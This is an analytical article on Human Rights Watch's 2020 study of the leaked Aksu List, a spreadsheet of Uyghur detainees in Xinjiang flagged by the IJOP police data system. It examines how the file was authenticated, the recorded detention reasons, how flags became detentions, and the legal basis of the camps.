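# The Aksu List: Human Rights Watch's 2020 Analysis of Xinjiang Detainees Flagged by Police Software

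## Where the list came from and how it was checked

The Aksu List is a leaked spreadsheet that names more than 2,000 Uyghurs whom officials in Aksu, a prefecture in China's Xinjiang region, sent to "political education" camps between mid-2016 and late 2018. In *China* (2020), a news release dated 9 December, Human Rights Watch concluded that a police data system had apparently flagged these people for officials to investigate. It also concluded that the system had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent everyday behaviour, such as phoning a relative abroad.

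### Xinjiang, the camps and the IJOP

About 13 million Turkic Muslims, including Uyghurs and Kazakhs, live in Xinjiang, in northwest China. The government has run a "Strike Hard Campaign" against terrorism in the region since May 2014, and repression intensified after Chen Quanguo became regional Communist Party secretary in August 2016. Human Rights Watch's May 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* dated the start of mass arbitrary detention to late 2016. The organisation's earlier *China* (2018) had estimated that transfers to the camps began around April 2016, which fits the first entries in the Aksu List better.

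The camps hold and indoctrinate people indefinitely, without charge or trial. Beijing calls them vocational training centres and says they are meant to stamp out terrorism and improve employment. Human Rights Watch cited a figure of up to one million people inside in 2019, while Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention* gives a figure of up to 1.8 million, which covers everyone held since April 2017. Article 37 of China's constitution requires a court or the procuratorate, the state prosecution agency, to approve every arrest. Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part in these detentions. Police officers and other administrative officials appear to have made the decision alone, and detainees had no access to a lawyer and no trial where they could contest it.

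A wholly owned subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a large state-owned military contractor, supplies the data system, which is called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). In March 2016, CETC announced that it had won a government contract for a program that would collate citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. This is a form of predictive policing, the use of data to pick out places or people for police attention before anyone has established a crime. Procurement notices that the Xinjiang police posted from August 2016 confirm the IJOP's existence. The platform's name comes from a Chinese army doctrine, "integrated joint operations", which relies on high-technology systems that join command, communications and surveillance.

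The IJOP collects data from cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, and from "wifi sniffers", which record the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supply number plates and ID card numbers. According to official reports Human Rights Watch collected, the system also uses records on vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal matters. People collect much of the remaining data. Since 2014 Xinjiang has sent some 200,000 cadres to visit residents at home, and officials must submit anything "unusual" they notice there. One interviewee said that owning a lot of books would count as unusual unless the owner had a ready explanation, such as being a teacher.

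The platform sends officials the names of people it marks as suspicious. Officials investigate each person, weigh other information such as conduct at political study meetings, and send some of them to the camps. How the central system works is still largely unknown. For the 2019 report, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a copy of the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the system, but had no login and never connected to the servers.

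Human Rights Watch issued the 2020 release on the Aksu list without a byline, so the analysis is credited to the organisation rather than to one person. The release quotes Maya Wang, then senior China researcher, who was the public voice of the findings. Wang seems likely to have played a large part in the work. The 2019 report on the app credits Wang by name with both the research and the writing, and Human Rights Watch's *Maya Wang*, a staff profile that now gives the title of deputy Asia director, mentions original research on China's use of technology for mass surveillance.

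### The file

An anonymous Xinjiang source gave the spreadsheet to the Uyghur Service of Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, in late 2018. The Uyghur Service passed it to Human Rights Watch in August 2020. Radio Free Asia's own story seems to date both handovers to late 2018, but this is probably a mistake, because Human Rights Watch gives separate dates. Neither organisation explains the gap of almost two years, and Human Rights Watch does not identify the source.

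The document is an Excel file with the title "List of IJOP Trainees". "Trainees" is what one would expect from officials who describe the camps as training centres. The columns include:

- the person's name and gender
- the date on which the person entered a camp
- the reason for the detention
- the number of the facility or cell
- the number of the batch in which the IJOP picked the person out
- the reason the IJOP picked them out, usually in a sentence or two

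Two of these columns give reasons. One seems to hold the officials' reasons for detaining a person, and the other the reasons the platform flagged that person. But Agence France-Presse, which saw parts of the file, reported in The Jakarta Post's *Big data 'turbocharged' repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020) that for many people the stated reason for detention was simply that the platform had flagged them.

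About half of the people listed are men and half are women. Human Rights Watch is confident that all of them are Uyghurs, and the file appears to come from a part of Aksu where Uyghurs make up 80 percent of residents. On the busiest day, officials detained well over 100 people, roughly one in twenty of those listed. This looks more like a round-up than separate investigations, though the file alone is not enough to confirm that.

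Detentions on the list begin in mid-2016, but the procurement notices for the IJOP start only in August of that year. Some version of the system may already have been running when the detentions began, or officials may have later assigned batch numbers to people they were already holding. There may also be no real gap, because Human Rights Watch blurred the exact dates. In any case, the organisation's qualifier "apparently" is appropriate, because the link between the software and each detention rests on what officials typed into the file.

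### The checks

A forged list of detainees would be easy to produce and hard for outsiders to expose, so the file's credibility depends largely on whether it contains details a forger would have struggled to get right. Human Rights Watch first showed the spreadsheet to Uyghurs abroad who came from the same area, and they identified 18 people on it as members of their immediate families. This is good evidence that the file contains real people from the right place. But the 18 make up fewer than one in a hundred of the names, and they are not a random sample, since only people with close relatives abroad could be identified this way. Human Rights Watch does not report whether the relatives could also confirm the dates or reasons beside the names.

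The file contained two foreign phone numbers, one of which still worked. The woman who answered confirmed that she was the sister of a detainee, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, and said that police had interrogated Ms. T at around the time of the recorded detention. Her independent knowledge supported the content of the entry as well as Ms. T's identity. This was only one entry, but no other check tested an entry's content as fully.

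The file also contained 27 Chinese mobile numbers. Human Rights Watch found 14 of them on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and in most cases the photos, names and locations pointed to Uyghurs from Aksu. Numbers picked at random would have led to people all over China, so this clustering shows that whoever compiled the file had the phone numbers of real local people, but not that those people were in a camp. Human Rights Watch also does not state that the names on WeChat matched the names in the spreadsheet.

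The ID numbers are only limited evidence that the list is authentic. Human Rights Watch compared the nearly 200 in the file with a Supreme People's Court website that lists people blacklisted under China's social credit system, and found two matches. Invented numbers would rarely match a real entry, because a Chinese ID number has eighteen digits, which encode a place and a date of birth, among other things. But the blacklist is public, and a careful forger could have copied two numbers from it. Human Rights Watch adds that the match rate of 1 percent is consistent with the rate for the Karakax List, a similar leak from another Xinjiang county that contains more personal detail and so allowed fuller verification. This comparison is weak, because two matches in 200 would be unsurprising for any underlying rate between roughly 0.1 and 3.6 percent.

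For 20 of the people who had gone into a camp after finishing a prison sentence, the file lists the crime. Human Rights Watch searched for their full names in the Supreme People's Court's database of verdicts and found none of them. It fairly points out that the database is far from comprehensive, but it doesn't give a figure for coverage, and how far the result counts against the file depends on that figure. If the database held one in ten of the relevant verdicts, all 20 searches would fail about 12 percent of the time even if the list were genuine. If it held one in four, the chance would drop to about 0.3 percent. Without knowing the coverage, it is sensible to treat this check as uninformative.

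Human Rights Watch also compared the list's wording with that of other official documents from Xinjiang and found it consistent. Two outside experts who had documented the repression there read the whole list and judged that it appeared authentic, citing its language and details such as how long people had spent in detention. Such experts would probably catch a clumsy fake but might miss one made by a forger who knew the same documents. Because Human Rights Watch does not name the two, readers cannot judge how much their opinion should count.

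The remaining evidence mainly concerns the source, who had also sent Radio Free Asia audiovisual material between mid and late 2018. Human Rights Watch analysed this material and concluded that it came from inside a detention facility in Aksu. The coordinates embedded in the files appeared to fall within a large building complex that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had already identified as a political education camp. Coordinates can be edited, but Human Rights Watch says its conclusion rests on further analysis, which it will not describe. If the conclusion is right, the source had access to a camp, or to someone who did, when the spreadsheet was last modified. Such a person could plausibly have obtained an internal list of detainees and would have taken a very large risk in sending it out.

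Together, these checks make a strong case that the file is a genuine official record, though none would be enough alone. A forger would have needed information about real families, working phone numbers, convincing bureaucratic language and material from inside a camp. The checks do much less to confirm individual entries. Ms. T's is the only case Human Rights Watch reports in which someone outside the Xinjiang bureaucracy supported the recorded reason for a detention. Agence France-Presse asked the governments of Aksu and Xinjiang for comment, but neither responded immediately.

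Later users of the list have mostly relied on this same work. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists described the list as "believed to be leaked from Xinjiang" in *Uighur repression 'turbocharged by technology,' confidential documents show*. Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents* treats it as a government record and refers readers to the Human Rights Watch release. Their acceptance shows that organisations that know the field find the file credible, but it is not a second authentication.

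### What Human Rights Watch withheld

To protect the source, Human Rights Watch obscured the exact location, the exact dates and some of the numbers in its analysis, and it has not published the full spreadsheet. Few people can have had access to both this file and the inside of a camp, so an exact place and date might be enough for the police to identify the source.

Outsiders cannot repeat Human Rights Watch's count because almost none of them have seen the list. The organisation gives one firm proportion for the recorded reasons, about 10 percent for "terrorism" or "extremism", and describes the rest by category and example. It does not report how many people officials detained for, say, travel or religious practice, or how it sorted an entry that mentioned both. The examples show that officials recorded such reasons, but readers have to trust the organisation on how common each one was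 and on its summary, "the vast majority".

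## What the list gives as reasons for detention

Human Rights Watch found that the IJOP had flagged most people on the Aksu List for their relationships or communications, or because they were related to, had travelled with or had stayed with someone the authorities considered suspicious. It published no frequency table, so "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. The flags came from both the prefecture and regional levels of the system, and these were the main grounds at both. It is unclear whether or how the analysis differed between the two levels.

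### Ms. T's phone calls

Human Rights Watch describes Ms. T's entry most fully. The platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries". The entry lists four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017 and gives their length to the second. The number belonged to her sister, who said that, because she lives abroad, the police who interrogated Ms. T asked specifically about her.

The sister has had no direct contact with her family in Xinjiang since then. She heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory five days a week and could go home only at weekends, presumably after her release from a camp. The sister believes the work is forced, and says Ms. T had been training for a different career. Human Rights Watch does not report any confirmation of this second-hand account.

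DW's *Uighur detentions 'turbocharged' by technology* (2020) quotes Maya Wang calling the list "the first time we have seen the IJOP in action in detaining people". Ms. T's entry is the best support for that remark. Its call figures almost certainly came from phone records, since an official is unlikely to have timed the calls by hand. But the entry doesn't give the rule the system used to flag her for four calls. The system might flag every call from abroad, only calls from certain countries, or only calls above some number or length. The police may also have been more interested in her sister than in the calls.

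### Religion, software, travel and papers

Human Rights Watch also compiled a list of the behaviour that the authorities appear to treat as suspicious, and religion takes up the most space in it. Officials recorded that people had studied the Quran without state permission, let their children study it, recited it, preached it without permission, or listened to such preaching. Some entries mention burqas, veils, long beards, or going on the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, without permission.

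Human Rights Watch also places two less clearly religious items under religious practice. One is having more children than family planning rules allowed. The other is marrying or divorcing outside the legal procedure, which covers Islamic marriage contracts and polygamy but also marriage below the legal age of 22 for men and 20 for women.

The list also gives the use of certain software as a reason for detention. It mentions Skype, the messaging app imo and virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around internet censorship, but Human Rights Watch singles out Zapya, a Chinese app that passes files directly between phones without an internet connection. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App* reports that Zapya's developer encourages users to download the Quran and share religious teachings. According to a leaked Communist Party bulletin from June 2017,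 the app had more than 1.8 million Uyghur users in Xinjiang, including nearly 4,000 "unauthorized imams". Roughly one in six of the region's Uyghurs therefore used Zapya, and only about 0.2 percent of those users were unauthorized imams, so having the app reveals very little about any one person.

Officials also treated a lack of data as grounds for suspicion. They recorded people as "off grid" for repeatedly switching off their phones or going missing for a time.

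The travel entries cover trips to countries the authorities call "sensitive", including Turkey, Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia and Kyrgyzstan. They also cover trips within China, to Beijing, Shanghai and the Xinjiang cities of Urumqi and Kashgar. Some people had left without notifying local officials, and others had no fixed address.

Mismatched identity covers people who used a phone number or ID card registered to someone else, held more than one household registration, or had forged papers such as marriage certificates. One person had lost an ID card that somebody else then used. A rule that flags mismatches between people and documents would catch both forgers and people whose lost cards were used by others, and the officials who reviewed this person's flag evidently did not correct for that.

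### Old records and vague labels

Some of the recorded behaviour was years or decades old. Officials detained one man for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and "let his wife wear a veil" in the early 2000s. They detained a woman for one trip to Kashgar and one overnight stay in Hotan, another city in Xinjiang, in 2013.

Human Rights Watch takes such entries as evidence of broad surveillance going back decades. That seems plausible for the 2013 trips, which could have left traces in hotel or transport records. It is less clear for the man listed for studying the Quran in the 1980s. A computer system is unlikely to have logged that, so the information probably came from a paper file, an informant, a home visit or the man himself under questioning. His entry shows that officials were willing to hold decades-old conduct against him, but not that anyone had been watching him all that time.

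Earlier detentions or convictions, for ordinary as well as political crimes, could also count against people on the list. In 2014 police held one man for 15 days for carrying a knife. Officials later sent him for political education because of that detention and because he had not "properly explained" the incident. Human Rights Watch groups another man's offence, failing to pay rent on his land, with resistance to official policies or "management".

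In other entries, officials described no act. They wrote that people were generally untrustworthy, were "generally acting suspiciously", or had "complex social ties" or "unstable thoughts". Human Rights Watch lists being young as a separate ground and translates the label as "born after the 1980s". The Chinese phrase is closer to "untrustworthy people born in the 1980s and 1990s", which would cover people aged roughly 18 to 37 in 2017. Because the phrase mentions distrust as well as age, it is not certain that officials detained anyone for age alone. But an entry with only this phrase contains no other reason for the distrust.

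### Terrorism and extremism

Officials gave "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for detaining about 10 percent of the people on the list, or just over 200. They tagged about 40 of these people for downloading or sharing "terrorist" or "extremist" content. The other 160 or more were related to someone who had downloaded or shared such content, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism.

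DW's summary that around 10 percent of those listed were in detention "over suspicions of terrorism" is easy to misread. For most of them, the recorded suspicion concerned a relative, and officials did not allege that anyone in this group had committed, incited, supported or plotted violence.

The list does not describe what the 40 or so people had downloaded or shared. Other records give some idea of what the labels could cover. Human Rights in China (2018), an advocacy group, collected notices that Xinjiang's internet regulator published in 2017 about people detained over online material. In one case, the "religious extremism" consisted of videos titled "women wearing burka", "wearing veils" and "jihad".

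More systematic evidence comes from Urumqi, the regional capital. In May 2023 Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked police list of about 50,000 files that the authorities considered "violent and terrorist", together with the results of phone searches over nine months in 2017 and 2018. A surveillance app had searched 1.2 million phones and found matches on about 1,400 of them, or roughly one in 860. The matches involved about 1,000 different files, which can be counted in two ways:

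| Type of material | Share of the matched files | Share of the flagged phones holding it |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material, such as Quran readings | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | nearly 9% | nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Not identifiable | 28% | 48% |

The file count suggests that the police were mainly looking for scripture, but the phone count suggests that a small number of gruesome videos had spread widely and accounted for many more of the flags. The phone count is more useful for judging the Aksu entries because the list records detained people. If Aksu resembled Urumqi, a fair share of the 40 or so may have had something gruesome on their phones, but few would have had anything that urged violence. Even this is uncertain because a large share of the material is unidentified, and a flagged phone in Urumqi did not necessarily lead to detention in a camp.

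### Suspicion as a ground for detention

Officials sent one man to a camp because "suspicion [of him] cannot be eliminated and would require further interrogation". Human Rights Watch concludes that the authorities presume Turkic Muslims guilty until proven innocent. It likens political education to preventive detention, in which the authorities hold people until they can establish their loyalty or, if necessary, instil it.

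The entry's wording closely follows an official instruction, which makes it stronger evidence for such a general conclusion than a single entry would otherwise be. Under the bulletin on Zapya that ICIJ published, officials had to investigate users "one by one" and put anyone they could not yet clear of suspicion in "concentrated training" for further screening. The official who wrote the Aksu entry was probably applying this rule or a similar one. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news".

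Under such a rule, the less an official knows about a person, the stronger the case for detention. That would help explain entries about people who were "off grid" or had no fixed address, since people cannot easily disprove a suspicion based on missing information.

Three entries also suggest that camp staff sorted people by obedience into three levels, "common management", "strict management" and "strong management", and moved those who disobeyed or "talked back" to stricter areas. Other entries show that officials let some people go home because they were ill, and one because she was breastfeeding, but sent people back once they had recovered. By contrast, none of the former detainees whom the UN human rights office interviewed for its assessment of Xinjiang said they had been able to go home for a visit (OHCHR 2022). Medical leave may have been rare, or practice may have differed between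 camps. In either case, sending people back after an illness is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that attendees were free to leave at any time.

### How much of the behaviour was lawful

Human Rights Watch says the system flagged the vast majority of people on the list for "everyday lawful, non-violent behavior", but "lawful" is harder to defend than "non-violent". Neither Human Rights Watch nor OHCHR identifies a law against getting phone calls from a sister, travelling to Shanghai or being born in the 1990s. However, other listed reasons were illegal, including forging a marriage certificate, marrying under age and holding more than one household registration, which Amnesty International says is prohibited under Chinese law.

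Many of the religious entries also describe acts that regional law restricted. Xinjiang's Regulation on De-extremification, which Human Rights in China reprinted in translation, took effect on 1 April 2017. Article 9 prohibits face-covering burqas, "irregular" beards that spread "religious fanaticism", religious marriage or divorce without the legal formalities, possessing extremist media, and deliberately interfering with family planning policy. National law also makes it a crime to possess material that the holder knows promotes terrorism or extremism. Some of the 40 or so people whom officials tagged for content could have been breaking Chinese law, though that law is broad.

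But the regulation's 2017 text does not provide for indefinite detention for breaches of Article 9 that are not crimes. For minor breaches, the police are to order a correction and give "criticisms and education". The more serious of these breaches lead to administrative penalties, which can include detention for days. The former detainees OHCHR interviewed had generally spent between two and 18 months in the camps. The 2017 text also calls for "group education", but does not provide for confining people for it.

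The regional government added legal provisions for the camps only in October 2018, close to the end of the period that the list covers. OHCHR concluded that detention in them had no apparent legal basis for a considerable time before that. The one exception it notes is an earlier law that allowed such placement for people who had completed sentences for terrorist or extremist crimes and whom the authorities still considered dangerous. This law might apply to some former prisoners on the list, but it required a court decision, and Human Rights Watch found no sign that courts took part. OHCHR also points out that a detention can comply with domestic law and still be arbitrary under international law, for instance when it punishes someone for practising a religion.

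A 2019 government white paper said that the camps held people who had taken part in terrorist or extremist activities, either through minor involvement or as convicts who remained a threat after their sentences. Officials in Aksu recorded terrorism or extremism for only about one person in ten, and in most of those cases because of a relative. The government could reply that veils, beards and extra children also counted as extremism, since Article 9 lists them. More entries would then fit the white paper's description, but "extremism" would include ordinary family and religious life, and it would still not include falling behind on land rent.

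Beijing has not made this argument about the Aksu List. RFE/RL's *Rights Group Details Role Of Big Data To Target Uyghurs In China's Xinjiang* reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the findings were not worth refuting and called Human Rights Watch "full of bias".

Human Rights Watch's published categories do not separate what appear to be officials' own reasons from those generated by the IJOP. "Unstable thoughts" seems to be a human judgement, perhaps from a home visit, while the length of a phone call seems to be a machine record. The categories therefore indicate what officials considered worth writing down, and only partly what the IJOP flags.

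The reason recorded for a detention may not have been the real one. Several former detainees told Amnesty International that officials gave them one reason when they were detained and another when they were released. Two said they were detained for trips that officials had approved in advance. A woman accused of being registered in more than one place had not known that she was still registered at her family's home, and believed the charge was a pretext.

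This uncertainty weakens the claim that the behaviour was lawful more than the claim that it was non-violent. An official who had evidence of a violent plot would have had good reason to enter it in the spreadsheet, because it would have justified detention far better than a reason such as a trip to Kashgar. Human Rights Watch does not say what crimes the people with earlier convictions had committed, so some of them may have been violent. But officials recorded no allegations of violence against the roughly 200 people held for terrorism or extremism, the group where such allegations would be most likely.

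## How a flag became a detention

The Aksu List includes only people who were detained in camps, so it cannot show how many others the IJOP flagged or what officials did between flagging people and detaining them. The fullest account of those steps comes from the mobile app that Human Rights Watch reverse engineered for its 2019 report, with help from Cure53, a Berlin security company. The version they examined came out on 20 November 2017, well within the period the list covers.

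### From data to a task

Officials used the app to enter residents' details during home visits, on the street, inside the camps and when people registered to travel abroad. The forms covered height, blood type, car colour, religion and politics, among many other things. The central system linked each person's answers to their ID card number and combined them with records collected by machines. In July 2016, for example, petrol stations began requiring drivers to swipe an ID card before filling up, which let the system compare the person at the pump with the car's registered owner.

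If the two differed, the system sent a local official an "investigative mission" with the person's details and a description of the problem. The official had to look into it, usually by questioning the person or their relatives, and fill in a feedback form made up mostly of menus. For unusually high electricity use, the options included new appliances, renovation work, being a farmer and "no explanation". The official then recorded whether the police should investigate further. According to official reports that Human Rights Watch collected, officials had to act on such leads the same day.

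The University of British Columbia (UBC) has translated work instructions for officials who handled the flagged names. The system sent the names to police stations and home-visit offices, which passed them to the smallest local units. The instructions cover people who had travelled to any of 26 countries that the authorities link to terrorism, people suspected of getting around internet censorship, and people who had been detained on terrorism-related charges. The document comes from a website of model essays for junior cadres, so its exact origin is uncertain, but UBC found similar descriptions in other state documents.

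At checkpoints the process could be much shorter. The system recognised people by their ID cards, faces or phones' identifying numbers. The app's code lists three possible instructions to the officer: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately. The code does not show how the system chose among them.

The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), which draws on a leaked police database from Urumqi, describes one task from beginning to end. The IJOP sent police an order to investigate a WeChat group called "Travelers" because many of its 200 or so members were relatives of people in custody. Police picked up one man, a Uyghur who had never heard of the group, and wrote that they did not suspect him. They still confiscated his phone and arranged for a cadre to watch his household, apparently because of his sister's religious activities five months earlier. The order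 mentions recent intelligence reports and instructs police to find out the organisers' motives. This reads like a human analyst's work, so people may have done some of the selecting centrally as well as in the field.

It is hard to establish how much the central software did by itself. Human Rights Watch called the central system "largely a black box" and could not rebuild every page of the app. From what it could see, much of the system ran on simple if-then rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. It could not tell whether the central system also used more complex analysis. Yang (2019), in *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs*, accepted that AI helped to gather the data, for instance through facial recognition, but found no evidence that the IJOP used AI to make decisions about individuals.

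*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), a later Associated Press investigation, describes a scoring step between flag and detention. It drew on internal documents, a leaked copy of the software and interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers. The software gave people tags such as "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned them, computed risk scores and decided whom to detain. Many of the scores were out of 100, with deductions for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or simply being Uyghur, which is closer to a points table than to a statistical forecast. Kang also reports that Landasoft made the software behind the IJOP, whereas Human Rights Watch names a subsidiary of CETC as the supplier. The two companies may have supplied different parts, but neither source resolves this.

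### Person types and network tools

The app gave officials a menu of 36 "person types" for special attention, the last of which is "other". Some have an obvious connection to violence, such as people who know how to make explosives and relatives of people who blew themselves up. Far more describe religious practice, travel, family ties or habits. These include unofficial imams, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", people who had stopped using a smartphone, and people who seldom used their front door.

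A separate menu listed 51 "suspicious" network tools. Most are foreign messaging services, such as WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, or VPNs. Much of what officials recorded on the Aksu List has a counterpart in the app, but some of it does not:

| Recorded on the Aksu List | Counterpart in the app |
|---|---|
| Hajj without permission | Person type |
| More children than the rules allowed | Person type |
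| Going "off grid" | Person type and investigative mission |
| Using someone else's phone number or ID card | Person type and investigative mission |
| Links to people abroad | Person type and investigative mission |
| Skype, L2TP, Payeco | On the list of tools |
| Zapya, imo | Not on the list of tools |
| Being young | None |
| "Unstable thoughts" | None |

The closest match is in relationships, the main ground for flags on the Aksu List. One kind of mission dealt with "problematic" individuals, and every category in it except "others" consisted of people related to someone else. That other person might have left the country, lost contact with the authorities or merely opened a new phone account. One person's behaviour could therefore bring a whole family under suspicion.

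The spreadsheet's mention of Payeco is some evidence that the file came from inside the system. Payeco is a Chinese payment service, an odd entry among foreign messengers and VPNs. Radio Free Asia's source sent the spreadsheet in late 2018, months before Human Rights Watch published the app's list of tools, so a forger would have been unlikely to think of Payeco without access to the app or to people who used it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the app had once been publicly available.

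Most of the mismatches also have plausible explanations. The menus show what officials could record, but the central system may have searched for other things. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that the user count in the leaked bulletin on Zapya came from an analysis by the surveillance system, so the system could identify Zapya users without this menu. The app also had a general option for software "that few people use", which resembles the Aksu List's term "minority" software and could have covered imo. Age is not among the person types, but it counted in the scores Kang describes.

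### The earliest detentions

The app cannot have played a part in the first detentions on the list, which date from mid-2016, because its first version came out that December, according to BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*. The Irish Times dates the rollout of the wider system to late 2016 and early 2017, and Human Rights Watch names Kashgar, not Aksu, as one of the first places where it was complete and in regular use. Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, so an earlier version of the system may have been producing names by mid-2016, but there is no direct evidence of this for Aksu.

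Officials seem more likely to have added the flags to these entries later. The app had a setting for collecting data from people already in the camps, and having been through "political education" was one of the 36 types. Its "off-grid" type covered absences as far back as 1 January 2016. Officials therefore routinely entered people they were already holding, along with things those people had done before the app existed. Human Rights Watch does not say how many of the detentions were before December 2016, so this could affect a handful of entries or a substantial share.

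### One week in June 2017

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) gives the outcomes for people the IJOP flagged in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. Zhu Hailun, a senior Party security official, told the prefectures to intensify their checks in a handwritten note on the bulletin.

| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | "Temporarily unable to be detained" |
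|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 (75%) | 542 (17%) | 237 (7%) |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 (68%) | none listed | 4,156 (25%) |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 (55%) | 79 (3%) | 290 (12%) |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 737 (28%) | 85 (3%) | 825 (32%) |

In its last column, the English translation lists Kashgar twice and omits Kezhou, but the figures add up to the stated total if the 825 belongs to Kezhou. The four counts of flagged people add up to 200 more than the stated total of 24,412. Even if the whole error were in Aksu's count, Aksu's camp share would rise only to 60 percent, and the order of the prefectures would stay the same.

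A flag did not automatically lead to a camp. In Aksu, 45 percent of the people flagged did not go to one that week, though some may have gone later. But the bulletin has no category for people whom officials had cleared. Across the four prefectures, officials sent 67 percent of those flagged to camps or criminal detention, and said they could not detain another 23 percent for the time being. These figures support the Irish Times's conclusion that officials considered almost everyone the system flagged to be worth detaining or watching more closely.

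Absence explains part of the difference between prefectures. The bulletin mentions people who had moved away, people who could not be found and dead people whose documents others were still using. The gap is still wide if everyone in the last column is left out, with officials detaining 99 percent of the remaining people in Hotan, 92 percent in Kashgar, 66 percent in Aksu and 46 percent in Kezhou.

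Local discretion seems the most likely explanation for much of the rest. Hotan put one in six flagged people into criminal detention, while Kashgar, with five times as many flags, listed nobody. The two populations are unlikely to have differed that much in their behaviour. The Party committee's rules also left room for judgement. They told prefectures to choose between criminal detention, the camps, interrogation and surveillance according to a person's tags and the tags' "harmful weights", with harsher measures for people who had several tags. Still, the system may have flagged different kinds of people in each prefecture, and some places may have run out of room in their camps. The figures also cover only one week.

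Public officials and students had a better chance of avoiding detention. Officials could write a guarantee if checks found no problem, and students could receive "criticism and education". The committee gave no similar instruction for farmers or shopkeepers.

### Quotas and leading questions

In mid-2019 Human Rights Watch spoke to an official who had helped carry out the IJOP's tasks. At first, the official said, a suspicious mark on an evaluation was enough for the village committee and police to take someone into custody. The people arrested early on had spread terrorism videos, funded a banned group or taken part in riots. Then every locality received an arrest quota, and officials "began to arrest people randomly". They picked up people who argued with neighbours, fought in the street, drank or seemed lazy, and accused them of extremism.

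Under a quota, officials start with a number and then look for people to fill it, the reverse of the process the app describes. Human Rights Watch's account comes from one anonymous person, but six former residents, officers and administrators also told Kang that Xinjiang officials had issued arrest quotas. If this happened in Aksu, some people on the list may have been detained mainly to meet a quota, with the IJOP supplying a name or a reason.

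Under the quotas, officials had detained people with little regard for evidence. But later, according to the official, they were tired and had too many tasks to do properly, so they asked questions that would clear them. When the system had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. If he said yes, they entered that everything was fine, which protected him from being flagged.

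In 2017 officials were mostly under pressure to detain people. The app scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and the crackdown also targeted officials who seemed disloyal, so being lenient put them at risk. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and that the people the system listed were "absolutely correct". In February 2018 the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, a Kazakh pharmacist, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss, who knew her and thought well of her, at first thought it was a mistake. Then he found her name in the system and told her she would end up in the camps, which she did.

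### No prosecutor and no court

Under Article 37 of the constitution, a prosecutor or court should have reviewed each arrest. The reviewer would not have been trying to complete IJOP tasks, and would have had to ask what crime the person was suspected of. For someone like Ms. T, who was flagged over phone calls from abroad, police may have had no crime to name.

In the June 2017 bulletin, the authorities told police to preserve evidence of crimes and pass it to prosecutors and courts. They mentioned no such step for people going to the camps, so officials could send people there without assembling a case. That week, officials sent 22 people to a camp for every one they put in criminal detention.

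Besides its rules on arrest, Article 37 forbids unlawfully depriving people of their freedom by detention or other means, so arguing that "education and training" is not an arrest would not solve the government's legal problem. Human Rights Watch also found no legal basis for the system's watch lists, because Chinese law lets police track people only as suspects in specific criminal investigations. Residents had no formal way to find out what information the IJOP held about them or to have errors corrected.

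### Precision, speed and the "fig leaf"

Chinese authorities say that their "sophisticated", "predictive" systems keep Xinjiang safe by targeting criminals "with precision". The only publicised successes that Human Rights Watch found in 2018 were the identification of one petty thief and one person involved in an unlawful financial transaction. According to the bulletin on the Zapya app, 32 of the users the system identified had joined terrorist organisations, or about one in 58,000.

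Yang reports that the government also points to the absence of terrorist attacks in Xinjiang since 2016. Even if mass detention helped prevent attacks, this would not show that the selection was precise, because detaining enough people at random might have the same effect. Yang argues that a predictive model is useful only to someone who wants to avoid false positives. The instruction that everyone "who ought to be taken, should be taken" suggests that the authorities worried much more about missing someone than about detaining someone wrongly.

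Everyone on the Aksu List appears to be Uyghur, although one in five residents of the area is not. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that its surveillance does not target any ethnic group, and most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious, such as borrowing a car, has nothing to do with ethnicity or religion. But if officials had applied neutral rules evenly, the list should contain roughly 400 people from other groups. Unless the authorities kept a separate list for those groups, either the central system or officials singled out Uyghurs.

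When Human Rights Watch released its analysis, Maya Wang said that the repression was "being turbocharged by technology" and that predictive policing platforms were "really just a pseudo-scientific fig leaf" to justify it. Both claims can be true if the first is about speed and scale and the second is about accuracy. No police force working on paper could compare fuel purchases with car registrations across a whole region, or send out more than 24,000 names in a week. Officials could use the names even if they were inaccurate, because each one gave them someone to investigate and a reason to write down. Qabylqai recalled that because the IJOP had listed her, "they didn't need to explain anything".

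The word "just" goes too far, though. In June 2017 the IJOP's lists determined whom officials went to check, and most of those people were in detention by the end of the week, so the system was more than a cover for decisions officials had already made. "Turbocharged" is easier to defend, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Transfers to the camps began before the app existed, cadres were already visiting homes, and officials trying to meet quotas could have filled many places without any software. The IJOP probably had its greatest influence on who came under suspicion, while officials, under heavy pressure to detain, decided who went to a camp.

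## What other records and later inquiries add

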